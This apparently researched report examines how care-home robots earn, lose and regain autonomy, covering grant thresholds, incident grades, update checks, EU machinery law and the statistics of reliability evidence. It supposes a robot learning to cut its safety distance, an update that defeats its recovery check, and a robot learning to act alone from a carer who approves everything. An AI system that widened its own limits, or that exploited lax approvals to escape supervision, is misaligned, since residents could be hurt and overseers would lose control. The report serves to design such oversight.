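|---|---|---|
| C0, C1 | No contact; working near people and interacting with them | No cap |
| C2 | Physical assistance | At most A2, with live supervision |
| C3 | Clinical actions and actions on the body | At most A1 |
| E0, E1, E2 | Controlled industrial site; certified institution; private household | Evidence from one class does not count in a higher one |
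| LM0, LM1 | Frozen software; updates only after checks | At most A4 |
| LM2 | The robot learns on site | At most A3 |
| LM3 | The robot learns from a whole fleet | At most A2, unless each site controls its own updates |

The meal robot is in classes C1, E1 and LM1, so it could eventually reach A4. If its manufacturer switched on fleet learning, the cap would drop to A2, because a lesson from another building could change the robot's behaviour overnight. Under the environment rule, even a thousand good hours in a warehouse don't count in the care home. The rule is probably too strict for evidence about brakes, which work the same way in both places, but reasonable for evidence about people.

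### From supervised to conditional autonomy

A grant can be provisional, earned, suspended or revoked. In Eide and Holt's own example, a care-home meal robot starts with a provisional grant at A2. To earn A3, it must meet four conditions over a continuous period:

- at least 400 supervised hours on this class of task at this site;
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, counting only those that its own behaviour made necessary;
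- correct use of the fallback ladder in at least 98% of exceptions;
- no unresolved incident involving a near miss or an injury.

If the care home's robot works six hours a day, it reaches 400 hours after 67 days and about 8,000 deliveries. It is allowed only one intervention in that time, because 0.25 per 100 hours is one in 400. If a carer pulls it back from a bed in the second week and stops it at the lift in the sixth, it has to reach 800 hours without a third intervention. At £15 an hour, 400 hours of a carer's supervision costs £6,000, and a home that is short of staff may be tempted to count hours when the carer was in the next room as supervised.

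To earn A3, the robot in the example must also raise its score for coping with unfamiliar tasks and surroundings, which was below the minimum.

Suppose the care home's robot meets all these conditions and the manager, as the named responsible person, signs the new grant. The rule for passing residents then changes from {0, 2} to {0, 2, 3}, and the robot may pass them with no carer watching. It still slows to 0.3 m/s and keeps the protective distance. It also still needs a carer's approval for hot soup, and the medicine room stays closed to it.

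Eide and Holt call these thresholds informed proposals and acknowledge that nobody has validated them. No operating data shows that 400 hours is better than 200 or 2,000. Eide and Holt hope for data from ROBOWELL, a Nordic research programme on robots in residential care that runs until 2029.

Wybe Labs accepted comments on the draft until 30 November 2026. As of 5 December, it does not appear to have published the comments or a revised version. In *ARC-2*, a follow-up paper published in November before the deadline, Eide and Holt (2026) extend the scheme to the time after a robot starts work. They present no tests of it and ask operators to contribute data. They also expand LEA as "Layered Envelope Authorization" instead of "Levels of Earned Autonomy", so the name seems unsettled. Wybe Labs develops governance tools for autonomous systems and would benefit if care homes adopted a scheme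 like this.

### After a near miss

Suppose the robot has worked at A3 for three months when a resident steps backwards out of her doorway. The robot detects her late and stops 3 cm from her walking frame. The draft has three grades of incident, and this one is in the middle:

| Grade | Incident | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | A departure from procedure, without injury | The system logs it and counts it against the robot's fallback record |
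| S2 | A near miss or a minor injury | The grant is suspended |
| S3 | An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person | The grant is revoked, and the operator must report the incident |

Almost all care home residents are vulnerable, so a small bruise would be an S3 incident. If the robot had rolled a few centimetres further and bruised her, it would have lost its grant altogether. Staff who find the robot useful therefore have a reason to record a light bump as a near miss. The home can reduce this temptation by having the bumper log every contact automatically.

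Eide and Holt recognise that operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have an incentive to avoid detection instead of fixing the fault. Their follow-up therefore adds a process for restoring a suspended grant. At first, a human confirms every consequential action before the robot carries it out. The robot then works through a trial period under full supervision. Before it regains its grant, an audit must establish what caused the incident and confirm the repair. A robot whose grant was revoked also needs a complete new assessment of its abilities.

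Confirmation alone would not make it safe for the meal robot to pass residents, so the carer would also have to stay and watch. Suppose the audit finds that an earlier knock had tilted the scanner. An engineer straightens it, and if the robot ever needs a new assessment, the test should include someone stepping backwards out of a doorway. Eide and Holt require this for confirmed failures that lead to recertification, so that a robot cannot pass just because the new scenarios happen to leave out its known weakness.

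When its permission is suspended, the meal robot should put down its tray and park instead of freezing in place. Eide and Holt leave open whether the software that withdraws permission is a safety function. If it is, engineers would have to show how rarely it fails.

### Why withdrawal is quick and widening slow

In Eide and Holt's follow-up, confirmed signs of trouble reduce a robot's freedom automatically, but only a human review can increase it. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) applies the same rule to software agents, one skill at a time. An agent gains more autonomy in a skill only with evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation. If quality drops, the system reduces that autonomy automatically.

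Suspending a safe robot costs much less than letting an unsafe one work alone. Suppose an alarm suggests that the meal robot has become worse at detecting people. Having a carer watch it again costs £90 a day. If the alarm is genuine and the robot keeps working alone, suppose the chance of a serious injury is 1 in 1,000 per day. At £5 million per injury, the expected cost is £5,000 a day. Suspension is therefore worthwhile if more than 1.8% of such alarms are genuine, so the home should suspend the robot even if 49 in 50 are false. By the same figures, delaying a deserved promotion for a week costs £630, while an undeserved promotion has an expected cost of £5,000 a day.

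Withdrawal also has to be automatic because people take time to decide. If a manager takes two hours to return a call, the robot makes another 40 deliveries in the meantime. Eide and Holt want each grant to state the longest permitted delay between detecting a problem and responding to it.

A robot's average performance is a poor basis for withdrawing its freedom. Eide and Holt compare a robot that averages 0.85 out of 1 but once fell to 0.20 with another that always scores 0.60. They base permission on the worst performance observed, because the higher average hides a known failure. They set a single low score aside until a repeat or a check of the measurement confirms it, because sensors and tests sometimes give false readings. If one delivery in 10,000 produced a false low score, a robot making 120 deliveries a day would have a 99% chance of at least one within a year. Without confirmation,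 the rule would eventually disqualify every robot. Collisions, excessive force and a sudden exit from the operating domain still trigger an immediate response.

Good results are harder to interpret than bad ones. Interventions may become rarer because the robot has improved, because the two frailest residents are in hospital, or because the carers have stopped paying attention. The person who signs the grant has to find out which, and has a good reason to because their name is on it. However, the care home's manager also pays for the supervision, which is a reason to sign early. The home could require a second signature from someone without that interest, such as the falls specialist.

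### Grading the evidence behind the permission

A grant sets out what a robot may do. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (July 2026) instead uses six levels to grade how well the evidence and safeguards support a claim that the robot can be trusted with a task.

| Level | What the evidence and safeguards support |
|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing yet, however impressive the demonstration |
| T1 | Narrow, predefined behaviour within physical limits, under constant supervision |
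| T2 | Selected skills, with a human ready to take over in time |
| T3 | A complete task under specified conditions, including detecting when to stop or ask for help |
| T4 | Several tasks, with foreseeable failures handled without an immediate human response |
| T5 | A claim that remains justified as software, tasks and conditions change |

An assessor considers capability, safety, the reliability of the whole system, the evidence, and how the operator manages the robot in use. The robot's overall level cannot exceed the lowest level supported on any safety-critical dimension. Suppose the meal robot merits T3 on everything except management, where it gets only T1 because nobody records which software version is running. Its overall level is T1, and more successful deliveries would not raise it, because someone first has to start keeping those records.

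A meal robot with an earned A3 grant should probably be at T3 or above. At T2 its safety still depends partly on a person stepping in promptly, and at A3 there may be nobody close enough to do so. A robot that only carries closed trays along one corridor could in principle reach T5, which is not the counterpart of A5 and does not imply unlimited autonomy.

The T levels have no numerical thresholds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves those to separate standards for each field, so a care home could not use the levels alone to decide whether to promote a robot.

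The two schemes also differ on how to respond when the surroundings change. Suppose the home gradually turns one wing into a dementia unit. Eide and Holt would call for a new assessment or a revised operating domain instead of reducing the robot's autonomy, because the robot itself has not changed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* allows a downgrade when the operating domain changes, which is safer for the residents. The robot built its record among people who mostly stepped aside, so the record is weak evidence of how it will perform around people who may grab its arm. A carer should therefore watch it until the new assessment is complete.

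Some grading schemes measure only ability. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot has five grades, from basic automation to a general model that controls the robot end to end. A robot in the top grade could still be at T1 if nobody monitored it properly. China's industry ministry is planning mandatory standards for humanoids, and any grades in them would be more useful to a care home if they covered safeguards as well as ability.

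### How an update can undo a record

A robot's record is evidence about the software it was running at the time. If a new version detects people differently, 400 good hours with the old version may not apply. But if every update reset the count, a robot that worked six hours a day and received monthly updates would never get past about 180 hours. Refusing all updates would preserve the record but leave known faults and security holes unfixed.

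*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends matching the new tests to the change. A minor change may require testing only the functions it affects, but a change to the robot's body, physical powers or core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system. A better average benchmark score does not by itself justify installing an update. In the care home, the robot might keep its record after getting a new voice, but it should return to supervision after getting a new person detector.

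Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, published a more detailed procedure in April 2026. It begins with four compatibility checks on each new version of a skill:

- Can the rest of the robot's software still call the skill correctly?
- Do the existing rules cover everything the new version can do?
- Does it behave much as expected, for example in how often it retries?
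- Can the robot still recover, or return to the old version, if the new one fails?

They illustrate the need for these checks with a grasping skill whose new version grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. All its grasps stay below the hard force limit, so the software that checks individual actions allows them. But the robot's recovery procedure relied on the alignment check, so the robot may no longer be able to undo a bad grasp. On the meal robot, the same update would raise the grip on a dry paper cup from 5.2 N to 7.3 N, close to the 8 N at which the cup buckles.

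A version that passes the checks goes through isolated tests and then a shadow stage, where it receives the same live data as the old version and proposes actions, but only the old version controls the robot. If the new version does well, it takes over under monitoring. The system restores the old version if the new one's behaviour deteriorates.

Qin and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. They compared it with a robot that never changed and one that installed every new version immediately. The table shows the results after six rounds of upgrades, averaged over 15 runs.

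| Measure in the final round | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Checked upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Rule violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The checks prevented unsafe activations, but with them, upgrades raised the robot's success rate by only 1.9 percentage points over having no upgrades, compared with 7.4 points for immediate upgrades. The difference between checked and immediate upgrades was not statistically significant, so it is uncertain how much the checks reduced the gain.

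In a separate test, the compatibility checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 good ones, leaving the other six to the later stages. The shadow stage was useful because 40% of the regressions the system detected did not show up in the isolated tests.

The stricter settings for places shared with people made the procedure less useful, because they stopped every faulty version but apparently also rejected about 64% of the good ones. Qin and colleagues call this figure a false-accept rate, but a system that stops every faulty version has no false acceptances, and their explanation refers to rejected upgrades.

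Returning to the old version worked in only about 80% of attempts, even in simulation. The care home should therefore not rely on it during lunch. An engineer can install the update while the robot is on its dock, confirm that the old version still loads, and have a carer watch the first rounds.

### What the robot may not change itself

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines with "self-evolving" behaviour (behaviour that changes through learning). These machines must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

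The European Union is also changing the AI requirements for machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Machinery is no longer subject to the AI Act's full rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead write those rules into the Machinery Regulation, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. They include Article 72, on monitoring products after sale, which Eide and Holt designed their follow-up to help operators meet. The meal robot's manufacturer would therefore have to look for that duty in machinery law.

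A robot that widened its own envelope could easily break these rules. Suppose the meal robot learns that it finishes delivering lunch sooner if it keeps 1.0 m from approaching residents instead of 1.24 m. It may not adopt the shorter distance, however many deliveries have gone well, because it needs the longer one to stop in time. A carer may not approve the change on the robot's screen either. The robot may still learn which of its permitted corridors is quietest at noon. It may also report that carers have approved the same request four hundred times and propose a new rule to the manager.

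The manager's authority also has limits. If the manufacturer assessed the risks on the assumption that a carer would watch the robot whenever it passed a resident, moving to A3 removes that protection, and the manager should get a revised assessment from the manufacturer before signing the grant.

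## How much evidence a wider envelope needs

In Eide and Holt's example, a meal robot can be allowed to work unwatched after 400 supervised hours with at most one intervention. A robot that isn't reliable enough can also meet this standard by luck. Nobody can observe a robot's true intervention rate directly, but a short calculation shows which rates are plausible given its record.

### What 400 hours can show

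Assume that interventions happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of none in n hours is e^(−λn), so a clean record counts against high rates. The usual convention is to rule out every rate at which a clean record would have less than a 5% chance. The highest rate left solves

e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The 95% upper bound of 3/n means that a robot with that failure rate or worse would produce a clean record at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the robot has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 3/n.

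After 400 clean hours the bound is 3/400 per hour, or 0.75 interventions per 100 hours, three times the limit of 0.25. The promotion test also allows one intervention. The chance of none or one is e^(−μ)(1 + μ), where μ = λn is the expected number. This falls to 5% when μ is 4.74, so one intervention in 400 hours raises the bound to 1.19 per 100 hours. The robot would need about 1,200 clean hours to bring the bound down to 0.25, or 1,900 hours with one intervention. At six hours a day, 1,200 hours take 200 days and cost £18,000 in supervision, compared with £6,000 for 400 hours.

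| True interventions per 100 hours | Chance of passing 400 hours with at most one | Chance of passing 1,200 hours with none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 55% |
| 0.25 (the limit) | 74% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 0.01% |

A robot with twice the permitted intervention rate therefore passes the 400-hour test about four times in ten. The longer test rejects almost all such robots, but it also rejects 19 in 20 robots exactly at the limit and nearly half of those with a fifth of the permitted rate. The home could reject fewer good robots by allowing up to five interventions in 4,200 hours. This test would reject the same share of robots at the limit, but it would take almost two years.

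The home also has to fix the start of the test in advance. Eide and Holt ask for a continuous period, but a manager who may pick any continuous 400 hours can wait for a lucky stretch. A robot with twice the permitted rate has a 93% chance of passing in at least one of the five separate 400-hour blocks in 2,000 hours. Similarly, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that bounds for a fixed number of trials are not valid if the tester stops when the results look good. Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the data, and one such test for comparing robot-control programs cut the number of trials by up to 32% without losing accuracy.

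Real interventions also come in clusters. A tilted scanner might cause five in one afternoon and none before or after, so 400 hours with the same residents and the same scanner contain less information than the formula assumes.

### Counting tasks instead of hours

For the 98% fallback requirement, the relevant count is the number of exceptions the robot meets. If the robot responds correctly with probability R, the chance of n correct responses in a row is Rⁿ. With R = 0.98, this falls below 5% at n = 149, so the robot needs 149 correct responses in a row to show 98% reliability with 95% confidence. One mistake raises the requirement to 236 exceptions. A robot that meets one exception a day would have only 67 by the end of its 400 hours, and handling all of them correctly would be enough to show only 95.6% reliability. Staff could stage the rest in a few days by blocking doorways and covering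 tables, but they would probably stage only problems they had already thought of.

Robotics research often relies on even less evidence. Most studies report success rates from about 20 to 40 physical trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of 72%, according to the intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). A sales demonstration of ten perfect lunches therefore doesn't rule out a robot that fails at one lunch in four.

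*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 physical trials. Telling apart two programs whose success rates differ by 20 points takes 57 matched pairs of trials, in which both programs start from the same conditions. It also recommends that testers define success beforehand, run the programs in mixed order, and have someone other than the author score the results without knowing which program is running. Testers can learn more from each trial by recording more than success or failure. For the meal robot, they might also record how much soup it spilled and how close its arm came to the resident's face. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines such measures with sequential testing to reduce the number of trials.

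### One injury in a million hours

These methods work for interventions and dropped trays, but serious injuries should be far rarer. If the home's target is at most one per million hours, the robots need three million hours without an injury under the rule of 3/n. One robot working six hours a day would take about 1,370 years to log those hours. A hundred robots would take almost 14 years, and a single injury would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours.

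Littlewood and Strigini described this problem for aircraft and railway software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has only an even chance of running another t₀ hours without failure, if nothing else is known about it. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore has to observe a billion failure-free hours first.

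Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, testing for nearly 12 times as long increased the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

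Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

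### Evidence other than injuries

Near misses are more common than injuries, so they are easier to count. If one near miss in 1,000 ends in a serious injury, the home can meet its target by showing that near misses happen less than once per 1,000 hours, which takes only 3,000 hours without one. But this argument depends on that ratio. If one near miss in 100 ends in a serious injury, the same record allows up to ten such injuries per million hours. The ratio can also change with the software. An update that stops the robot from getting stuck behind chairs would reduce interventions without making it any better at detecting a resident on the floor. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) likewise conclude in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a falling trend in takeovers by human drivers is not a suitable basis for safety claims.

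Engineers can also separately test each step that leads to an injury. Suppose the main software would drive the robot into a resident once in 10,000 hours, and the independent protective stop fails once in 100 emergencies. Together, these rates give one collision per million hours. Supporting the two figures takes 300 successful staged stops with a dummy and 30,000 hours of operation, about 1% of the three million hours needed to test the combined rate directly.

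As with the enforcement layers, the multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini report that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the stop fails in one in ten of the cases that the main software gets wrong, the robot hits ten people per million hours. The staged tests should therefore use those cases.

Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but its results can be consistently too high or too low. Badithela and colleagues correct for this by repeating some simulated trials on the physical robot. For example, a simulated meal robot might place 92% of trays correctly over thousands of trials. In 50 further trials, it succeeds 90% of the time in simulation, but the physical robot succeeds only 84% of the time under the same conditions. The simulation overestimates success by six percentage points, so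 the corrected estimate is 86%. The method also gives a valid confidence interval. In their experiments, it reduced the number of physical trials needed by 20–25%, but gave no reduction when simulation and reality differed too much. A reduction of a quarter is useful for measuring tray placement, but to measure injuries the home would need a reduction of more than 99%.

### What an assessor believed beforehand

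Engineers test a robot's brakes and analyse its circuits before it works among residents. Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the operating record, but this normally requires a complete prior distribution, which states how likely each possible failure rate was before the robot started work. Few assessors could justify a complete prior, and when the record contains no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's details.

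Zhao and colleagues ask for less. In their conservative Bayesian method, the assessor states a design goal ε, which is stricter than the required rate p, and a confidence θ that the robot meets the goal. Many prior distributions fit those statements, and the method uses the least favourable. It puts the good robots exactly at ε and the bad ones just above p, where a clean record is hardest to tell from that of a good robot. After n clean hours, the confidence that the robot meets p is approximately

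θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

For the meal robot, p is one injury per million hours, and ε might be one per 100 million.

| Confidence in the design beforehand | Clean hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 755,000 |
| 94% | 195,000 |

The last two rows show the method's weak point, which is that a manufacturer can avoid three-quarters of the testing by persuading the assessor to raise θ from 90% to 94%. For cars, Zhao and colleagues found that 69 million miles were enough with 90% prior confidence, but 476 million were needed with 10%. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, describes this work as the writer's own and concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove for this reason.

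A good θ has to come from something engineers can check. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. The maker's past success is weaker evidence. After ten successful products out of ten, a formula in Littlewood and Strigini gives a probability of only 11/12, or 92%, that the next will succeed. This also assumes that the first ten are known to have met their targets, and for a target of one injury per million hours, that is as hard to show for the earlier products as for the new one.

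A home can also limit the risk it takes on an uncertain claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work on staged deployment, in which developers predict safety only for a limited period ahead and lengthen that period as evidence grows. If the meal robot were ten times worse than its target, the chance of a serious injury would be 0.2% over a month of 180 hours, compared with 20% over ten years. The home could therefore let it work unwatched in one corridor for a month before deciding about the next.

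### Adding up hours from different homes

A fleet gathers hours quickly, but its robots work in different places. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites. If the care home counted every fleet hour as its own, good results from a hundred quiet homes could hide problems in its own difficult corridor. Eide and Holt's 400 hours must all come from the site itself, which wastes most of what the manufacturer knows.

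Partial pooling lies between these extremes. It estimates how much the homes differ and gives the fleet's record less weight the more they do. A common version assumes that the homes' true intervention rates follow a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that never goes below zero. If a home has had k interventions in n hours, its estimated rate is

(a + k)/(b + n)

Here a/b is the fleet's average rate, and the fleet's record counts as b hours of evidence at a new home. To find a, divide the average by the standard deviation between homes and square the result. If the average is 0.1 interventions per 100 hours and the standard deviation is the same, a is 1 and b is 1,000 hours. If the standard deviation is half the average, a is 4 and b is 4,000 hours.

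| Method | Estimate per 100 hours after 400 hours with no interventions | Estimate after 400 hours with two |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0 | 0.50 |
| Partial pooling, homes differ widely | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Partial pooling, homes are similar | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Full pooling with 100,000 fleet hours | 0.10 | 0.10 |

This makes the 400-hour test look more reasonable for a robot with a good record elsewhere. Where homes differ widely, the fleet's record is equivalent to 1,000 extra clean hours, so 200 clean hours at the new home bring the 95% bound down to 0.25. A new model with no fleet record would need 1,200 clean hours to reach the same bound.

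The calculation needs records from enough homes to estimate how much they differ, and three or four are too few. It also assumes that the new home resembles the others, so it does not apply to a dementia unit if none of those homes has one.

Zhao and colleagues show that a small doubt about whether a new setting is as safe as the old one can add millions of miles of testing. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to show that it is as safe there as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further testing. With 99% certainty it needs another 19 million miles, and with 80% it needs 170 million. The second city can require more miles than the first because the assessor started with strong confidence in the car's design for the first city, but for the second has only the weaker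 belief that it is no more dangerous. The same figures apply to a new software version in the same city.

### Hours that prove less than they seem to

Many of a robot's hours are too easy to provide much evidence for widening its limits. Wang (2020), in *Reliability Engineering for Long-term Deployment of Autonomous Service Robots*, reports that a university's receptionist and tour-guide robots worked for 108.7 hours in their first deployment but interacted with people for only 22.1 of them. If the meal robot also spends about a fifth of its time near residents, only about 80 of its 400 hours bear on whether it may pass them unwatched. With no interventions in those 80 hours, the upper bound on the intervention rate is 3.75 per 100 hours near people. The home should count the times the robot passes a resident as well as its hours.

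Missing reports have a similar effect. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that US figures under-report injuries by 25% and crashes by 60%. If carers failed to record 60% of interventions, 1,200 hours with no recorded interventions would put the upper bound on the true rate at 0.63 per 100 hours. The home would need 3,000 such hours to reach the bound that 1,200 would give with complete records. Cases where a carer should have stepped in but did not also go unrecorded.

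A log that omits the type of failure can make a system look more reliable than a detailed log would. Salako and Muhammad studied a car's safety monitor, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They asked how many more correct decisions the monitor must make after one failure to regain an assessor's confidence. When the log omitted the type of failure, a finite number was enough. When the log included it and the assessor had assumed only a minimum for the overall failure rate, no number was enough, because a good monitor might almost never fail in that way. For each detection error, the meal robot's log should therefore record whether the robot stopped for a shadow or missed a resident.

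Repairs, like other updates, interrupt a robot's operating record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, which could make the software worse by any amount. The repaired version has to run for a long time before anyone can be confident that the fix added no new fault.

### What 1.25 million deliveries show

Diligent Robotics makes Moxi, a one-armed wheeled robot that carries medicines and samples around hospitals. Moxi robots have made more than 1.25 million deliveries in over 25 US hospitals, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). The average task takes 20 to 26 minutes, according to The Robot Report's *Diligent Robotics hits 1M picks with Moxi robot in healthcare settings* (2025), which comes to roughly 420,000 to 540,000 hours in total. That is a large record for a service robot, and if nobody had been seriously injured in that time, it would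 put an upper bound of about six or seven per million hours on the rate of serious injuries.

A delivery total leaves out injuries, near misses and failed attempts, so a buyer would first have to ask whether anybody was injured. The total also leaves out how much help the robots had. Nurses at one hospital near Seattle told Proof News, in *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, that Moxi often got lost and eventually needed a person to accompany it. At another hospital, a nurse said Moxi had wedged a colleague into the corner of a lift, where she was stuck until the robot got out. That trip would still count as a delivery if Moxi then dropped off its load.

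Both hospitals later gave up the robot. If hospitals with awkward buildings tend to drop out, more of the later deliveries come from easier buildings, and the fleet's average improves without any change in the robot. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals. Five confirmed that they still used Moxi and the rest did not reply, so the number of dropouts is unknown. A few nurses' accounts cannot establish a failure rate either. Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, says that the early deployments helped the company improve how the robot uses lifts.

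The robot has also changed. In August 2026 Diligent began installing Moxi 2.0, which has new sensors, a faster computer and a model that keeps learning from the whole fleet. In The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), Thomaz said that the first generation "often had to move conservatively" and that the new one can move with more confidence. The old deliveries are therefore evidence about a more cautious robot. Diligent also plans to expand into housing for older people, where fewer of the people in the corridors will be staff used to working around the robot.

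For a care home, a complete log of 10,000 deliveries by the new model in similar homes would be more useful than the total. At the same average task time, those deliveries would take about 3,800 hours. If nobody had needed to intervene, the upper bound would be 0.08 interventions per 100 hours, well below the limit of 0.25.

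## Learning from supervisors, and how far their trust can be relied on

A carer who supervises the meal robot approves some requests, refuses others and occasionally takes over. Basich and colleagues designed a "competence-aware system", in which a robot learns from these responses how much help it needs in each situation. This approach could save carers a lot of work, but only if their responses are a good guide to what the robot can do safely.

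### How the robot learns from approvals and refusals

The robot gets feedback at only two of its four autonomy levels. At level 1, where it asks first, the carer approves or refuses. At level 2, where she watches, she overrides the robot or does nothing. From past responses, the robot estimates how likely each response is for a given situation, action and level. It then looks for the plan with the lowest total cost, including the carer's time, that uses only the levels the profile κ permits.

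Suppose the robot needs to open the door of room 12. Asking permission takes a minute of the carer's time. She refuses one request in ten and then spends another three minutes opening the door herself, so the average is 1.3 minutes. If she watches the robot instead, that takes two minutes, and she takes over one time in 20, again for three minutes, so the average is 2.15 minutes. If the robot works alone, it gets stuck one time in 20 and takes ten minutes to free, an average of half a minute. Working alone therefore takes the least time on average. Basich and colleagues define the robot's competence as the most efficient level of autonomy, given perfect knowledge of the human's responses.

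The cost of a level the robot has never tried is unknown, and trying levels at random could hurt someone. Basich and colleagues therefore use gated exploration, in which the robot may propose a level next to its current one, but a human must permit it before the robot tries it. The robot is more likely to propose a level with a lower expected cost. In the care home, the manager should give this permission, because a new level changes the envelope.

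Basich and colleagues tested the system on a simulated robot that carried packages across a campus with doors and road crossings. The table shows how it divided its actions on one repeated errand.

| Run | Robot works alone | Human watches | Robot asks first | Human does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41.7% | 0% | 45.8% | 12.5% |
| 25 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 0% | 0% | 18.2% |
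| 150 | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |

The robot worked alone less often at first, because it spent half its actions on run 25 trying out supervision. By run 150, after about 275 responses from the supervisor, it chose the optimal level in almost every situation it could still meet on that errand. With random errands, it needed about 375 responses and 450 runs to do the same across the whole campus. At two minutes each, 375 responses would take a carer 12.5 hours, far less than the 400 supervised hours in Eide and Holt's example. But this was a simulation, and real carers are less predictable.

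Basich and colleagues also prove that the robot eventually settles on the most efficient level of autonomy in every situation. The proof assumes that the human nearly always responds to the same request in the same way, with probabilities that do not change over time. The robot must also keep encountering every combination of situation and action, and the human must be willing to permit each level on some path from the starting level to the most efficient one. The result holds only as the number of runs grows without limit, so it does not give the number of runs needed.

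Supervisors' responses will probably change at first, while they learn what the robot can do. Basich and colleagues expect the responses to settle if the robot's abilities stay fixed, and suggest a training period and standard criteria for approval. A software update to the robot could make supervisors' responses change again.

### Doors that look the same to the robot

A consistent supervisor can seem random to a robot that does not record what she bases her decisions on. Suppose the meal robot can push doors open but cannot pull them, and does not distinguish between the two kinds. The carer approves every push door and refuses every pull door, but the robot keeps asking about both, which is safe but tiresome.

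In their follow-up, Basich and colleagues let the robot search for the missing feature. Once it has at least 30 responses to the same request and still cannot predict the next one, it examines features that its sensors record but its planner does not use, such as a door's colour, size and opening mechanism. It picks the feature most strongly correlated with the responses and trains a new predictor on three-quarters of those responses. It keeps the feature only if predictions for the remaining quarter improve enough.

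Basich and colleagues made the test harder by matching door colour perfectly to door size in one building and choosing 5% of the supervisor's responses at random. The new system still added only features that the supervisor actually used. With random errands, it reached the optimal level of autonomy in nearly all situations, while the original system improved by only a few percentage points. On a single repeated errand, however, the new system never learned why the supervisor refused some road crossings, because it used only one crossing.

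The method can only find reasons that the robot's sensors record. If a carer refuses to let the robot into room 12 because the resident has just had bad news, the robot might wrongly attribute the refusal to the time of day.

### What a supervisor allows and what is safe

Basich and colleagues acknowledge that the system is only as competent as the supervisor believes it to be, because its competence depends on the supervisor's responses. Underrating the robot wastes its abilities, while a carer who overrates it may let it hurt someone. The follow-up explicitly assumes that the supervisor knows the robot well enough to stop it attempting tasks it cannot do.

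The convergence proof does not require this knowledge. A carer who presses "yes" to every request without looking satisfies the proof's conditions on feedback, since her responses are consistent and never change. The robot would soon learn that she allows it to work alone, whether or not it can do so safely.

Such a mistake is hard to undo because the robot gets no feedback at level 3. In Basich and colleagues' simulation of a self-driving car passing an obstacle, the car settled on doing the whole manoeuvre unsupervised after fewer than 60 responses, and then received no more. The care home would therefore need another way to learn of failures, such as the bumper's contact log.

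### How people respond to a robot that makes mistakes

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known experiment on excessive trust in robots. A robot guided each volunteer to a meeting room, but for some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then simulated a fire by setting off an alarm with artificial smoke, and the robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door the volunteer had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly.

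Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports a total of 42 volunteers, most of them students. Some followed the robot even when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. The sample is small. Even if all 13 people who saw the robot fail followed it, the true rate of following could be as low as 79%. The volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger.

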